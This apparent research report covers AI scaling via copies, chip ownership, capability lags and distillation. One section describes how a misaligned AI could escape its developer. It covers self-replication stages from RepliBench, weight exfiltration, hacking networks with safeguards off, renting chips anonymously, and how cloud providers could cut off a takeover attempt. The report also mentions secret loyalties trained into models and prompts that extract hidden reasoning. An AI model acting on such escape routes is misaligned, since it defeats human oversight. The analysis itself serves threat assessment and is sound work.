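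Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much answers varied in groups of 1 to 30 small models. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents gave answers no more varied than those of one agent. They mostly agreed before the debate started. On maths problems with open answers, 30 agents that did not see each other's work gave about as much variety as six independent agents, while 30 that debated gave less variety than two independent agents.

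During the debate, more agents switched from wrong answers to right ones than the reverse, but the team did no better than agents that reconsidered their own answers. Mixing models from different families was the only change that raised the limit on what a team could achieve. If the trend on maths problems without debate continued far beyond the 30 agents tested, 10,000 copies would be equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

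Communication also takes more compute as a team grows. If every agent reads what every other agent writes, doubling the team quadruples the reading. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grows in this way and that performance rises to a peak and then falls as agents are added. On logic and algebra, one model's accuracy dropped by 27% when the number of agents went from one to eight.

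In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling a team from 10 agents to 20 reduced the efficiency of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 99.8% to 73.2%. Most models still finished more tasks in total in the larger teams. *Silo-Bench* (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents and found that the models of the time largely could not manage the coordination needed at 50 or 100.

Teams do better when each agent has its own part of the problem. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026) divided a fleet of robots among several agents, which had to plan collision-free routes. Each agent changed only its own robots' routes, using a score that took account of the others. A team of three found collision-free plans in every run, and on a larger task six agents searched about twice as fast as one. Using six times the agents to double the speed is worthwhile for someone in a race, even though it is a poor return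 for someone paying by the hour.

More attempts help only if somebody can recognise the best one. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran three copies of an agent in parallel on machine-learning engineering tasks. This improved the best result, but the result the agents chose to submit was about as good as a single agent's.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used a far larger team than any in these experiments. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents, all running an unreleased model, took 88 hours to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force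 acts on the fluid. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form a computer could check line by line.

OpenAI started by assigning groups of agents to every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents working for about 50 hours solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem, so they moved agents to it from other problems and showed them the Euler result. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others.

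Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. That seems right, since people chose the problem and decided when groups should share ideas. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving it, about 270 per agent, or three an hour. The 10,000 agents could form 50 million pairs, so most pairs can't have exchanged a message. Dividing the agents into groups avoided most of the communication overhead that hurt smaller teams in the experiments.

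The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes. That equals more than 2,000 years of one person's working days at the rate of human thought that Epoch AI uses, or 65 to 650 years at the rate GPT-5 used tokens on METR's software tasks. Neither rate was measured on mathematics or on this model, but both suggest that copying let the agents do lifetimes of human work in less than four days.

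It was also fairly cheap. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models were already producing 130 billion tokens every ten minutes in 2025. The new model probably needs more computing power per token, but the company could still have run many such projects at once.

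The run doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents added, because nobody repeated it with 1,000 and OpenAI switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through. The Euler result came from a team a hundredth of the size, so a strong model with few copies can also achieve a lot.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to running many copies of an AI. A computer can check a finished proof, so only one attempt has to succeed. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 63%. Attempts by copies of one model are not independent, which is a good reason to push groups of copies towards different approaches. Copies can also check intermediate results before building on them, and they don't have to wait for laboratory experiments.

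An attacker trying to break into a computer system can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked. Copying may therefore help more with cyberattacks than with political strategy, where it is hard to tell good advice from bad until much later.

### Work that is hard to check

Most work has no automatic check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

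The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

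That preference makes it harder to fix the other problems by adding more copies. If a developer had one copy write a report and a hundred others review it, the reviewers would tend to like the report for the same wrong reasons. Similarly, if a thousand copies each wrote a research plan, the plans could all be unoriginal, and the copies could then choose badly among them.

Models have a separate weakness in judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety projects. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models that are better at mathematics are evidently not always better at judging research, though 92 pairs is a small sample and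 the experts' choices may be wrong.

Copying would solve this problem too if judges made independent errors, but copies of one model tend to err together, as they did in the prediction-market experiment. With independent errors, a majority vote of 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 98% of the time. Voting among copies that are right less than half the time could even make the result worse.

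AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and these tasks. A model can quickly check whether a piece of code runs faster, but it is harder to tell whether a new training method will still work on a much larger model, and finding out usually requires an experiment.

### Copies and experiments need the same chips

Copies and experiments both run on chips, so a developer that runs more copies may have fewer chips left to test their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that AI companies have enough researchers but too little computing power for experiments. It also argues that if a company trained a model and then filled the same chips with millions of automated researchers, as is commonly imagined, it would have nowhere to train the next model. Its very rough guess is that developers use 60% of their chips to serve customers,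 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments. It concludes that a company should run no copies unless they have better ideas than the best human researchers.

That conclusion is too strong. The magazine quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini model who guessed that the project would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. If compute were the only limit, it should go ten times faster. The guess fits a simple model in which progress grows with compute to the power 0.7 and with the number of researchers to the power 0.3. Ten times as many equally good researchers would then double the speed of research, and a thousand times as many would make it about eight times faster. These gains are large, but much smaller than the increase in researchers. The exponents come from one person's offhand remark, so they only illustrate how experiments could limit the value of copies.

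Dean expects a leading company to deal with the shortage by changing how it uses its chips. In the forecast, the share used for experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share used to serve customers falls from 33% to 13%. Dean allots only 6% to running the automated researchers because more of them would just wait for experiments. Dean still forecasts that AI will speed up research 2,000-fold by the end of 2027, which requires the copies to learn far more from each experiment than people do.

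Copies might find bugs before an expensive run begins, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. But some questions about large models may be impossible to test without a lot of compute, and even very good researchers would have to wait for the results. A rival with fewer copies but as many chips for experiments might therefore keep up better than you would expect from the number of copies.

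The shortage of chips for experiments may matter less outside AI research. Developing weapons still requires factories and tests, but hacking, propaganda and planning depend much less on physical resources and testing, so a developer could use its extra copies for these sooner.

### Copying to other people's machines

If a misaligned AI runs only on its developer's chips, the developer can shut it down by turning them off. An AI that could copy itself to computers its developer does not control would be much harder to stop.

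*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the skills an AI would need to replicate itself. It divided self-replication into four stages: getting money and computing power, copying the weights out of the developer's systems, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The test had 86 tasks in 20 groups. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed in 15 of the groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this fell to 9.

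In the tests, models could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that they were improving quickly and might need only a little more ability or some human help to pose one.

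Those models are now well over a year old. A more recent test is relevant to part of the problem, though it didn't require models to replicate themselves. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that security experts had reviewed and in which nobody had deliberately left a way in. The models had to find a way in by themselves, with the safeguards that normally block such requests switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

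This is strong evidence that the best models can break into well-defended systems, which would help with stealing weights or taking over other people's machines. It is weaker evidence about the later stages, when a copy has to find enough hardware and stay on it undetected.

Hardware is a serious obstacle to running escaped copies of the largest models. Dean's 10-trillion-weight model takes up 5 terabytes, while an H100 holds about 90 gigabytes, so storing the weights alone would take more than 50 H100s. Nobody could run the model at a useful speed on a network of hijacked home computers. A version a fifth of the size would still need about a dozen H100s. Escaped copies would have to get into data centres, whose operators would probably notice that thousands of expensive chips were being used without permission.

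However, an AI could do a lot of work with relatively few chips. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers on 480,000 H100-equivalents comes to about 15 workers per chip. An AI that gained the use of 10,000 such chips could therefore do the work of around 150,000 people, if it needed about as much compute to run as GPT-5. The developer would still have far more copies, as long as those copies were loyal to it.

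If the AI could earn money online, it could rent chips instead of stealing them, and the cloud company might never learn who was using them. Identity checks, one of the hurdles that stopped the models in 2025, would then matter more than network security.

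## Measurements of concentration and of how fast rivals catch up

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, mostly from a few very large American companies, so they depend on those companies to keep copies of their models running.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

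Epoch AI begins with estimates of how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have supplied since 2022. It divides the chips among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own research on large data centres. It then converts each chip into H100-equivalents based on its top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which is low-precision calculation. The data leave out some owners, and the figures for individual companies are rough. For example, the chips Google designs total almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

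A chip's top speed is also an imperfect guide to how many copies of a model it can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that chips' performance at running models can improve much more than their raw speed.

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. Since 5% of the world total is about a million H100-equivalents, a year of smuggling on that scale would add roughly a tenth to the Chinese figure. Bogaart and colleagues report that China's share since 2022 is about 10% and the United States' share is 72% when measured by where chips end up instead of who owns them.

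These shares could change quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. A company or government that outspent everyone else on chips for a year or two could go from owning almost none of this computing power to owning a large share, if chipmakers would sell to it.

### Who uses them

Counting chips by user gives a different ranking. The table shows December 2025 estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which cover chips used for research, training and serving customers.

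| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI has published that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into chips using an assumed mix of Nvidia models, and the company's reported spending on cloud services gives a similar number. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how much of each company's computing power goes to its frontier lab, so either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have been ahead.

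Converting these numbers into shares also requires an estimate of how many of the world's chips are running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. These estimates put OpenAI's share between 11% and 15%, which agrees with the 10% to 15% in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

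That newsletter also concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half. The median estimates for the five sum to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so the conclusion depends on chips going into service fairly quickly. CoreWeave, a large cloud company, took about three months to put chips into service in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year, which favours the lower share.

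OpenAI split its chips about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Half of its 1.74 million chips is 870,000, nearly twice the number Epoch AI used in its earlier estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 7 million workers. On the same assumptions, OpenAI could have run the equivalent of about 13 million workers at the end of the year.

The leading developers' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world total grew. In a deliberately naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world produces chips.

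### Owners and tenants

Google owns about three times as much computing power as Google DeepMind uses. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which includes selling its own models to companies, and the rest is shared between DeepMind and internal services such as recommendations. In mid-2025, Meta used about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. Developers also rent computing power to each other. SpaceX has agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year.

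Some copies of a developer's model are entirely outside the developer's control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI thinks this might add 25% to the computing power behind those models. OpenAI gets part of the revenue but doesn't operate the chips. If OpenAI's leaders tried to seize power, they could not simply order those copies to help, though a secret loyalty trained into the model might still affect the copies.

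If a tenant tried to take over a country, its cloud company could cut the power or the network connection, lock the tenant's accounts, or refuse to supply more chips. The company's staff would not need to outwit the AI, as long as they acted before it had somewhere else to run.

A cloud company would have to notice a takeover attempt before it could shut it down, and it doesn't normally examine what its customers compute. A plot carried out through hacking or political advice might look like ordinary use. The company would also be cutting off one of its largest customers, possibly on weak evidence. Large AI developers also rent from several cloud companies. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed deals with Amazon and Google, so any one of them could shut down only some copies of its AI. Renting therefore protects against a slow or visible takeover, but much less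 against one that is over in days.

A company that rents out its chips could also take them back for its own use. If Google ended its rental contracts and gave all its chips to DeepMind, DeepMind would have almost three times as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and Anthropic would lose part of its supply. Amazon also has a model, Ergo, which is about six months behind the best. The use figures describe what each developer can do today, and the ownership figures are a guide to who could change that by breaking contracts.

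### People and publications

Research talent is harder to count than chips. Epoch AI puts the number of employees at the frontier developers at roughly 10,000. This suggests a small profession, but it doesn't show how many of those people the work depends on. Pay is some evidence that companies think it depends on a small number of them. In 2025, for example, Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers very large sums to join Meta's new lab.

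Researchers who change jobs for higher pay can help rivals catch up as well as help a leader stay ahead. Meta made frontier AI its priority in late 2025, and on April 8, 2026 it released Muse Spark, with a score that the best American models had first reached 62 days earlier. Hiring was only part of the reason Meta got this close, since it also had more chips than almost anyone.

Epoch AI's database indirectly shows how much developers still publish. It lists how much computation was used to train the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, all from late 2025, and Epoch AI rates these figures as likely to be right. It has only a speculative estimate for GPT-5, and none for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The leading developers have evidently stopped publishing even this basic figure, while some of their followers still publish enough for outsiders to work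 it out. This roughly matches Kokotajlo's model of hoarding, although publishing the size of a training run is different from publishing the methods behind it.

The same data show why a large share of the chips doesn't guarantee a long lead in quality. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. By these estimates, training it took about an eleventh of the computation used to train GPT-5. Part of the difference is probably because Moonshot could learn from the leading models.

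### How to measure a lag

A lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of ability and the follower reaching it. Researchers take the follower's score on some scale and look for when the best closed models had that score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale that sets GPT-5 at 150.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from the company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured this way, the lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model is released and grows until a better one appears.

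Ties complicate the calculation. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from January 1, 110 from March 1 and 120 from May 1, and an open-weight model comes out on July 1. If the open-weight model scores 112, the lag is two months, because the best closed model passed that score on May 1. If it scores exactly 110, Raschka would count from March 1, when the best closed model reached that score, and get a lag of four months. Epoch AI would count from May 1, when the best closed model surpassed it, and get two months.

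The choice matters more for Epoch AI because it treats a slightly lower score as a tie. Every score is uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI measured how long ago that day's best open-weight model would have matched the frontier by this rule. The average was four months, and it rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score.

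Frontier scores also rise in jumps as new models are released. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the follower's score usually falls between those of two frontier models. Measuring the lag from the weaker model's release overstates it, measuring from the stronger model's release understates it, and fitting smooth curves is a compromise.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored 160 on a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Mid-October was 7.4 months after the release of GPT-5.4 and 5.8 months after the release of GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a range between these two figures.

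### What the measurements show

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the 20-hour attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

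The table also includes a 2026 analysis of nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are kept secret so that developers can't train on them.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general index | 4 (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
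| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight models, hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best Chinese open-weight model | 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model | 6 |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 |

Some of the differences come from the methods. AISI compares one release date with another, while Barry counts up to October, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for at least four weeks. The two results for hacking are therefore closer than they look. The rise from three months to four in Epoch AI's figures may not be real. The earlier estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and it averaged over levels of ability instead of over days.

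In every row but the last, followers lag by less than eight months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The analysis of 17 benchmarks is the strongest reason to think the usual figures are too low. It set a series of thresholds for each benchmark, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones 4.3 months later. About 110 such intervals remained after checks that the benchmark had tested the models likely to have passed the threshold first.

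The most natural explanation for the longer lag on private tests is that open-weight developers train more heavily for public ones. They may practise on similar problems or fail to remove the actual test questions from their training data. If so, private tests are the better guide to ability on new problems, and the lag on real work could be longer still. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tried to automate its own staff's tasks, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

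But private tests have faults that exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. Two of the private tests have also been partly accessible to the companies that make closed models. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass early by luck. The true lag in general ability may lie between the figures in the two rows.

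Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months, for models released in most of 2025, to 4–7 months. Using an Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was widest, at 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024, and has recently been about 2 to 3.5 months. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was narrowest in January 2025 and has widened since.

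The trend could show whether followers stay a fixed time or a fixed amount of progress behind. From August 2025 to April 2026, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 to 159, about 13 points a year. By November 11, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174, a pace of about 27 points a year. If followers were a fixed amount of progress behind, their lag in months should have roughly halved. In Raschka's data, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro. That change is in the expected direction, but two models from one company are too few to settle the question.

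### The gap between the leaders

An open-weight model three months behind may not matter to a takeover if another company is one week behind with as many chips as the leader. The gap between the top developers is much shorter than the lags in the table, at least for released models.

GPT-4 held the top place on Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023. No model since has led for nearly as long. The Decoder reports, based on Epoch AI's data, that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

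Those seven weeks are not quite the gap between developers, because a company can overtake itself. GPT-5.4 Pro led for exactly seven weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. A better measure is how long a record stood before a different company beat it. The scores and release dates published by Epoch AI give these intervals:

| Record holder | Beaten by | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI), August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
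| Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI), February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

The median is 23 days, but most of these contests were close to ties. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by less than a third of a point, while the uncertainty range for GPT-5.2's score ran from 151 to 161. The table is good evidence that three companies were very close together, but weak evidence about which was ahead on any given day.

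The top scores were still close in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a five-point lead. Before the end of November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it on the index, but not on the work that Epoch AI's own staff do.

Another index, from Artificial Analysis, gives a different order. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in October and Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53. If that ranking is right, one of the closest rivals to the leading developer is a Chinese company that gives its weights away.

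### Models that outsiders cannot test

These comparisons use release dates, but a developer can use a model before releasing it. The real lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its own. Suppose an open-weight model is released three months after the closed model it matches. If the leader held its model back for four months and the follower released immediately, the real lag is seven months. If both waited equally long, the real lag equals the public lag.

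The few known delays before release vary a lot. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on October 23, 12 days before publishing the weights, so it was at most 52 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 rather than 64. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners 13 days before releasing it to the public. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it 117 days later, in April 2025. That delay is longer than most of the public gaps between leading developers, and it doesn't include the time before the announcement.

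From April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders of important software, because it judged the model too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had comparably strong abilities. GLM-5.3 still scores five points lower than Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, so it has not fully caught up. But restricting access gave the defenders only about five months before a similar model was public.

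Outsiders could date the stronger model correctly in this case because they knew it existed, but they can't date a model its developer never mentions. Epoch AI acknowledges that, partly for this reason, its lag estimate probably understates the true gap. The error fairly clearly runs in that direction for open-weight followers, since they have little reason to hold back a finished model they intend to give away. Among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it could run in either direction. The company with the best public model might be second internally, and a gap of 23 days between releases would be compatible with a real lead of several months for either company.

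### Catching up without the chips

A follower that matches the leader's model also needs as much computing power to match the leader's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would produce only a tenth as much, even with an equally good model.

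The same holds for whole countries. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents, while OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million. China could be three months behind in the quality of its best model and still be unable to run as many copies as one American company.

Open weights could be most useful to those who have chips but no frontier model. If 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025, nearly 10 million of them were in use outside the five developers, almost six times as many as OpenAI had. Together, the users of those chips could in principle run an open-weight model a few months behind the best one, in far more copies than any single developer could. But the chips had many owners and were already being used for other work, so someone would have to persuade or order the owners to switch them over in time to make a difference.

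## Recent cases of AI leads kept, matched and copied

Followers usually catch up with a leading AI model within months, but a leader can block some ways of catching up more easily than others. A leader could pull away by no longer selling its best models if followers mostly learn from products on sale, but secrecy would help it much less if they find the same methods by themselves.

### What DeepSeek learned from o1

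In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1's preview version on several benchmarks. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls in the newsletter Interconnects that DeepSeek moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies did.

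OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users and kept most of the training method secret. But rivals learned from the announcement that the approach worked, and that scores rose with both more thinking time and more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Learning from a rival which idea works can save a developer with few chips months of testing. Suppose a company has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and testing each takes all its chips for two months. On average, it would need eleven months to find and finish testing the right one, but only two if a rival's announcement revealed which one it was.

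DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason by reinforcement learning without worked examples. Training rewarded it for correct answers to maths and coding problems that a computer could check. Its score on AIME, an American maths contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. This is good evidence that a developer with a strong ordinary model could get most of the way to matching the leading reasoning models once it knew what to try.

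OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also copied its models. It accused DeepSeek of tricking them into revealing their hidden reasoning, as Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* US security agencies have since accused DeepSeek of using material from American models to train both R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. If they are right, R1-Zero's starting point had already been trained partly on material from rival models. The announcement and any copying may both have helped DeepSeek, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

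To keep rivals from learning what DeepSeek learned from the announcement, a leader would have to hide that a new kind of model exists, so it could not sell the model.

Catching up became even easier after DeepSeek and others published weights and methods. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese developers began building general-purpose models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many of them roughly matched the best open-weight models within six months.

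### Copying through access

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

On September 8, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, naming the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu AI's international name). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it considerably shortens development and lowers its cost. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also argue that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost leaves out what it spent on data taken from American models.

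The companies allegedly hid their identities by sending requests through resellers and proxy services, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. They sometimes prompted a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which can expose reasoning the provider meant to hide.

The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they do not allege that it directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete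 commitments. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere too, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models to build competing ones.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer, since American officials want to justify restrictions and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

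After Anthropic made its accusation but before the agencies made theirs, Lambert wrote that the data MiniMax and Moonshot collected could noticeably improve their models, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open model Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training.

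But Lambert doubted that distillation was crucial. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a model worse, so using those answers well is a research problem. The best models also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, where a model has to learn from its own attempts. Another company's model cannot supply those attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power.

Later models support this view to some extent. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, as saying that the results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Lambert credits K3 to good work on known ingredients such as data, algorithms and training tools, and thinks it helped cut the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. A clean test would require one of these companies to train the same model with and without the American outputs.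 Until someone does, distillation most plausibly saves followers time and chips but does not account for most of what their models can do.

The US official's view implies that followers would slow down sharply if a leader stopped selling access. On Lambert's view, they would lose a cheap source of training data but keep most of their ability to advance. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained an Alibaba model partly on about 5,000 answers from o1, warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

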